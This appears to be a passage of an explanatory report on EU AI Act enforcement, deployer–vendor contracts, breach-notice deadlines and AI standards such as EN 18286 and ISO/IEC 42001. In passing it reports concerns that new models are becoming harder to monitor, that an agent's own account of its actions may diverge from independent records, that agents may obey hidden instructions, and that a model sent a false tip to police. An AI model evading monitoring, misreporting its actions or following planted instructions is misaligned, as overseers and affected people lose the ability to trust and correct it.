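The AI Office has few people for its new tasks. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put its evaluation unit at 36 people in July. Uuk cites a September New York Times report of about 40 people in its AI safety unit. Both figures cover only part of the AI Office and may describe the same people. The AI Omnibus has made the AI Office responsible for many agents as well as for models, but the law's promise of adequate resources is subject to the EU's budget procedure. The Commission's detailed rules for AI Office proceedings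 concerning AI systems were still a draft in November, when the Future of Life Institute published its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The institute asked for stronger protection for third parties who give the Commission information. These could include deployers that report a fault in their vendor's agent.

The Commission has started by asking AI companies questions. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports that more than 30 companies received requests about safety, security and copyright around the beginning of September. In November, after the summer's incidents, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details. According to Uuk's summary, it asked how many incidents happened, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have changed their risk assessments and safeguards.

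Critics want the Commission to move faster. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's party, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face intrusion from a company's blog post. In an open letter, three civil society groups urged EU leaders to follow up the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to verify companies' claims about their models.

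The Commission's requests concern the companies behind the models. They include a question to OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. If the companies confirm this, deployers will have even more reason to check an agent's own account of its actions against independent records.

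## Contracts, standards and certificates that customers ask for

Most deployers will have to show customers evidence about their agents long before an authority asks for it. The GDPR, NIS2 and DORA already require many organisations to check the companies that handle their data or run services for them, while the AI Act's high-risk duties have not started yet.

Suppose a customer service company with 60 employees answers emails on behalf of an electricity supplier and a bank. It rents an agent from a vendor, and the agent runs on another company's model. The customer service company is the deployer. Under the GDPR it is also a processor, because it handles personal data for the electricity supplier and the bank, which are the controllers. The vendor and the model company are its sub-processors.

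### Why customers have to check

| Law | What the customer must do | What it will probably ask the service company |
|---|---|---|
| Article 28 GDPR | Use only processors that offer "sufficient guarantees", under a written contract with audit rights | Which companies receive our customers' emails, and how do you protect them? |
| Article 21 NIS2 | Manage the security risks of its direct suppliers, including their specific weaknesses and how securely they develop software | What can the agent reach, and how do you test it? |
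| Articles 28 to 30 DORA | Investigate technology suppliers before signing, list the contracts in a register and include certain clauses | Can we and our supervisor inspect your systems, and how would we leave? |

DORA covers the bank's contract only if the bank is buying a technology service, which the regulation defines as a digital or data service provided through IT systems on an ongoing basis. Sixty people answering emails hardly fit that definition, but an agent that answers thousands of emails a day through the company's own platform comes much closer. Introducing the agent may therefore require the bank to renegotiate what was an ordinary service contract, so the company should tell the bank before the launch rather than at the next annual review.

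The service company also needs its customers' written authorisation before it passes their data to the vendor and the model company. If either fails to protect the data, the service company is fully liable to its customers under Article 28(4) GDPR.

### Matching the two contracts

The service company can safely promise its customers only what its vendor has promised it. It should therefore negotiate both contracts together.

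| Subject | What it needs from the vendor | What it can then offer customers |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | A list that includes answering bank and energy customers, and agreed help if it later wants a high-risk use | A promise that the agent will do nothing else with their data |
| Logs | Export of complete entries, also after the contract ends | The entries about their own emails, without other customers' data |
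| Model changes | 30 days' notice | 20 days' notice, after ten days of testing |
| Incidents | Notice within hours of the first suspicion, including weekends | Notice a few hours later |
| Audits | Inspection rights, or recent independent reports | The same rights, extended to the bank's supervisor where DORA requires it |
| Assessments | Data flows, known limits and test results | The facts they need for their own data protection impact assessments |

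The GDPR helps with some of these clauses but not with model changes. A processor with general authorisation must tell the controller before it adds or replaces a sub-processor, so customers would hear about a switch to another model company. But they might not hear about a new model from the same company, which could change the agent's replies just as much.

The contract should also forbid the vendor from training its own models on customers' emails. A vendor that decides for itself to do so becomes a controller for that training under Article 28(10) GDPR and would need its own legal basis.

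Audit rights are harder to obtain, because a vendor with 5,000 customers will not want to host an inspection by each of them, and inspecting a shared system could expose other customers' data. If the agent supports a critical or important function of the bank, DORA requires unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit, but it lets the parties agree on other forms of assurance where an inspection would affect other clients' rights. For other functions, the bank can accept less.

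Liability limits often differ between the two contracts. Suppose the company accepts liability to the bank of up to €1 million, while the vendor limits its liability to the company to one year's fees (€36,000). If the vendor causes €1 million of damage, the company or its insurer must cover the other €964,000. A small company may be unable to change the vendor's standard terms, but it can refuse to accept more liability to the bank than it can pay.

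### How notice periods use up 72 hours

Suppose the model company discovers that outsiders have read some of the emails, and each company in the chain takes all the time its contract allows to report it.

| Step | Time allowed | Time since discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Model company informs the vendor | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Vendor informs the service company | 24 hours | 48 hours |
| Service company informs the electricity supplier | 12 hours | 60 hours |

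The electricity supplier would usually have 72 hours from the moment it received the notice, because data protection regulators treat a controller as aware of a breach once its processor has informed it. If the 72 hours ran from the discovery instead, only 12 would remain. Even so, when the supplier received the notice, outsiders would have had its customers' data for at least two and a half days, and an authority might ask why the supplier had accepted such a slow notification chain.

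The electricity supplier may also learn of the leak before the service company's notice arrives at hour 60. If a customer sends it convincing proof 20 hours after the discovery, its GDPR deadline is hour 92, which is 32 hours after the notice. If the incident is also significant under NIS2, the early warning is due at hour 44, 16 hours before the notice. The supplier can still send the warning on time, but it would know little more than what its customer told it.

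With periods of eight, four and four hours, the electricity supplier would learn of the incident within 16 hours. The wording matters too, because a period of "one business day" that starts at 5 p.m. on Friday could end at 5 p.m. on Monday, 72 hours later. A period that starts only when the vendor "confirms" an incident could delay the news even longer. A better clause might read: "The vendor will inform the company within four hours of first suspecting an incident, on any day of the week, and will not wait until it knows the cause."

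If the model company refuses to change its terms, the service company can make itself less dependent on others to notify it. For instance, its own mail gateway could alert it directly to unusual recipients. This would detect data leaving by email, but not a break-in at the model company.

### The EU's model clauses

The Commission adopted standard clauses for contracts between controllers and processors in 2021, in Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/915. They cover audits, sub-processors and help with breaches, but were not written with agents in mind. Like the GDPR, they do not set a deadline in hours for processors to report a breach.

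A group of public procurement specialists supported by the Commission published updated model clauses for AI in March 2025, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The clauses are voluntary and help public bodies buy AI from outside suppliers, so they would suit the city's benefits office better than the customer service company. They leave out payment, intellectual property and liability, among other things. They also predate the AI Omnibus, so a buyer has to check them against the amended Act.

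A private company can borrow from both sets, but it would still have to write its own clauses on the agent's permissions, model changes and incident deadlines.

### What each document proves

Customers often ask for a certificate because it is easier to check than a set of logs. The table shows what the most common documents cover. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

| Document | What it covers | What it leaves open | Status |
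|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How a company manages AI, including policies, responsibilities and risk assessments | Whether a particular agent works safely | Published in 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | How a company manages information security | Whether an agent obeys hidden instructions | Published; current edition from 2022 |
| SOC 2 report | An independent auditor's opinion on a company's security controls and, optionally, on matters such as privacy | Controls at companies that the report excludes | An audit report, not a standard |
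| EN 18286, formerly prEN 18286 | The quality management system that Article 17 of the AI Act requires of high-risk providers | How the deployer uses the system | Published in July 2026, cited in the Official Journal in October |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management by providers | Risks specific to the deployer's setting | Draft |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Whether the deployer keeps and reads the logs | Draft |
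| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity of AI systems | Permissions that the deployer grants | Draft |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging, in an international standard | Whether the deployer keeps and reads the logs | Draft |

An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate applies only to the scope printed on it. If the vendor's scope is "hosting services in Frankfurt" and a separate team in another city runs the agent, the certificate provides little evidence about the agent. The customer should also ask for the statement of applicability, which lists the security controls the vendor has chosen and explains why it has left out any others.

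For a Type 1 SOC 2 report, the auditor examines whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. The service company should ask for a Type 2 report and read the exceptions, which record controls that failed. It should also check whether the report excludes the model company, because auditors may leave out the controls of a vendor's suppliers. Many reports also list controls that the customer must operate, such as removing the accounts of employees who leave.

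Under Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773, financial firms may not, over time, rely solely on certificates and audit reports for critical or important functions. Under the GDPR, an officially approved data protection certification can help to show that a processor offers sufficient guarantees. ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2 are not approved certifications of this kind, but they can still be part of the evidence.

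### Why ISO/IEC 42001 does not replace EN 18286

The European Commission's *General FAQ* on standards rejects an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as proof of compliance with the AI Act, though a vendor may present it as such. The Commission accepts that ISO/IEC 42001 helps companies set up a management system for AI, but finds that its goals and definitions do not match the quality management system the Act requires. It therefore asked for a separate European standard.

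ISO/IEC 42001 and Article 17 of the Act differ mainly in who decides what the management system is for. The standard lets a company set its own objectives for AI, within the standard's requirements, while Article 17 prescribes much of the system's content, including a strategy for regulatory compliance, monitoring after sale and a procedure for reporting serious incidents. A company could therefore meet the standard without having a procedure that meets the Act's 15-day reporting limit. Much of the work can still serve both purposes, so a certified vendor does not have to start again.

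Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 gives providers that follow it a presumption of conformity, because it is cited in the Official Journal. Authorities must then prove a breach. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the adoption of EN 18286 to 12 July 2026 and the start of its legal effect to 14 October, after the Commission published Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. Vendors that followed the standard between those dates did not yet have the presumption.

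The presumption from EN 18286 covers only a provider's quality management system, not the accuracy or security of an agent, and deployers get no presumption at all. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) therefore exaggerates, even for providers, when it says the standard "changes everything". The ten areas in which the Commission requested standards concern providers and their systems. Human oversight is one of them, but the standard will cover how a provider designs a system for oversight. The benefits office would still have to show that its own caseworkers are competent and have enough time.

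Deployers benefit indirectly, since they can ask a vendor which standards it followed. From December 2027, they can also check a new high-risk agent's EU declaration of conformity, which must refer to any harmonised standards used. Each standard cited in the Official Journal has an annex that matches its clauses with the Act's requirements. If a customer asks about hidden instructions and the vendor refers to EN 18286, the annex will show that the standard supports a different requirement.

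### The drafts are still changing

The next harmonised standard for the Act may not be ready for some time. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft of prEN 18228, did not go to the national standards bodies for comment until May.

Customers should be careful with claims that an agent "complies with" a draft standard, because even the numbering has changed. In the January 2026 working documents that Nannini and colleagues used, prEN 18229-1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight. By July, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, listed these as three separate parts, with only logging still in part 1. A vendor that cites prEN 18229-1 may therefore mean all three subjects or only logging, so the customer should ask for the date of the draft.

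The first editions may also have known weaknesses. To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that certain delayed standards could skip the final formal vote if the earlier consultation had a positive result. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the committee would then deal with comments from that consultation in the next version. This is a reasonable trade-off for having standards before December 2027, but the published text could leave a good objection unresolved.

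Nannini and colleagues report that the draft standard on risk management requires providers to consider how autonomous and adaptive a system is. They also find that recent research on attacks against agents, including OWASP's top ten, came too late to be included in the cybersecurity drafts they examined. They cite a report in which the Future Society, a non-profit organisation, predicts that the standards will "likely fail to fully address risks from agents". The drafts may have improved since January, but a deployer should still keep testing its agent's permissions after prEN 18282 is finalised.

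A planned technical report on assessing the impact on fundamental rights, listed in the Luxembourg data sheet, could help deployers directly. It would give guidance and carry no presumption of conformity, but a town hall could use it alongside the Commission's template.

### The dispute over closed meetings

The committee that writes these standards, JTC 21, does not publish its agendas, minutes or list of members. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, complained about this to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that a few large companies dominate the work, and wanted the Commission to disclose the experts' affiliations and apply rules like those for its own expert groups.

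In its reply, the European Commission described standard-setting as a private, market-driven activity based on consensus. Seven of its officials were registered as observers in the committee, but they did not write the standards. The Commission stressed that it reviews each standard before citing it, and that member states and Parliament can object afterwards. The campaign group had earlier asked for the experts' affiliations and a working group's minutes. The Commission replied that it did not hold the affiliations and did not receive the minutes directly.

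The Court of Justice has treated harmonised standards as part of EU law since 2016. In 2024, it found an overriding public interest in access to the finished texts. In an April 2026 letter to the Commission's president, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman pointed out that the Court had not decided whether this interest extends to minutes and lists of participants.

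The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the inquiry found no maladministration, because the Commission monitors the process and reviews the results properly. The Ombudsman still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness, and made several suggestions.

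The Commission's review can prevent a standard from contradicting the Act, but it is less useful for finding out why the committee chose one acceptable solution over another. Suppose the committee considered requiring providers to log every tool call an agent makes, then settled for a summary. Both might satisfy Article 12, but the benefits office would find it much harder to explain a refusal with only a summary. Without minutes, outsiders could not tell whether the committee rejected full logging for technical reasons or to save vendors money.

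### Do certified companies have fewer incidents?

There appears to be no good evidence yet that ISO/IEC 42001 certification reduces incidents with agents. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025, but it still took two months to detect and report its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police. The case shows that a certified company can miss an agent's mistake for weeks, but it does not show how many mistakes there would have been without certification.

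Comparing certified companies with uncertified ones would not show whether certification reduces incidents. Careful companies are more likely to seek certification, so they might have fewer incidents anyway. They may also keep better logs and so discover incidents that others overlook, which would make certification look harmful.

The number of companies is another problem. Suppose 4% of uncertified companies have a serious incident with an agent each year, and certification halves the rate to 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, a one-year study would need this many companies in each group:

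*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.02 × 0.98) / (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,137

That makes more than 2,200 companies, and they would all have to record and disclose incidents in the same way. Insurers may eventually have data like this, because they see claims from many companies and can ask which certificates each one holds.

Until then, a customer can learn more from a vendor's incident record than from its certificate. The service company could ask how many incidents the vendor's agent had in the past year, how long each took to detect, and what the vendor changed afterwards. If the vendor reports no incidents, the company should ask how the vendor would have detected one.
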